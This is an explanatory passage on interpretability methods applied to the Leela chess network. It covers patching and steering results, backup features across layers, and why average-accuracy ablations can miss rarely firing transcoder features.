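A feature can matter even if removing it leaves the chosen move unchanged. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* applied Leela's move-selection stage to the activations of earlier layers and found 8,648 hard puzzles in which an earlier layer ranks the right move first but the final output doesn't. Patching showed that the squares of future moves still matter in these puzzles. In one of them, cutting one attention entry in layer 12 lowered the probability of the right move from 5.8% to 1.0%. Leela chose the wrong move either way, so recording only its choice would have missed the effect.

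The study also steered Leela to give less weight to the opponent's threats, which recovered the solutions to 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set, the share of solved puzzles rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, well above the average for 50 random directions. But the researchers had calculated the steering direction from the gradient of Leela's move preferences, so it was bound to influence the choice of move more than a random direction would. The result is good evidence that a preference for safe play overrides the solutions, but it doesn't identify a feature for threats.

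Backup paths can hide a feature's effect altogether. Lin and colleagues found that features with similar functions occur in several layers of Leela, so removing any one of them changes the output only slightly. Similarly, Zhang found that removing the features for square 8 had a clear effect in layer 4 but almost none in layers 2 and 3, perhaps because later layers recomputed the information or other features supplied it. Removing a group of related features together can expose these backups. The control should then be an equally large and active group of other features, because removing more features usually causes more damage.

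Averages can hide effects that occur only in rare positions. Zhang removed the least active transcoder features until accuracy fell to about 99.5%, and in layer 1 only 205 of the 820 features that ever fire had to remain. Some of the other 615 may still matter, because removing a feature that fires in one position out of 1,000 could make every prediction there wrong and lower the average accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. A feature's effect should be measured in positions where it fires and its supposed concept makes a difference. For the feature that detects lines to h7, those are boards where no other line makes the move legal.
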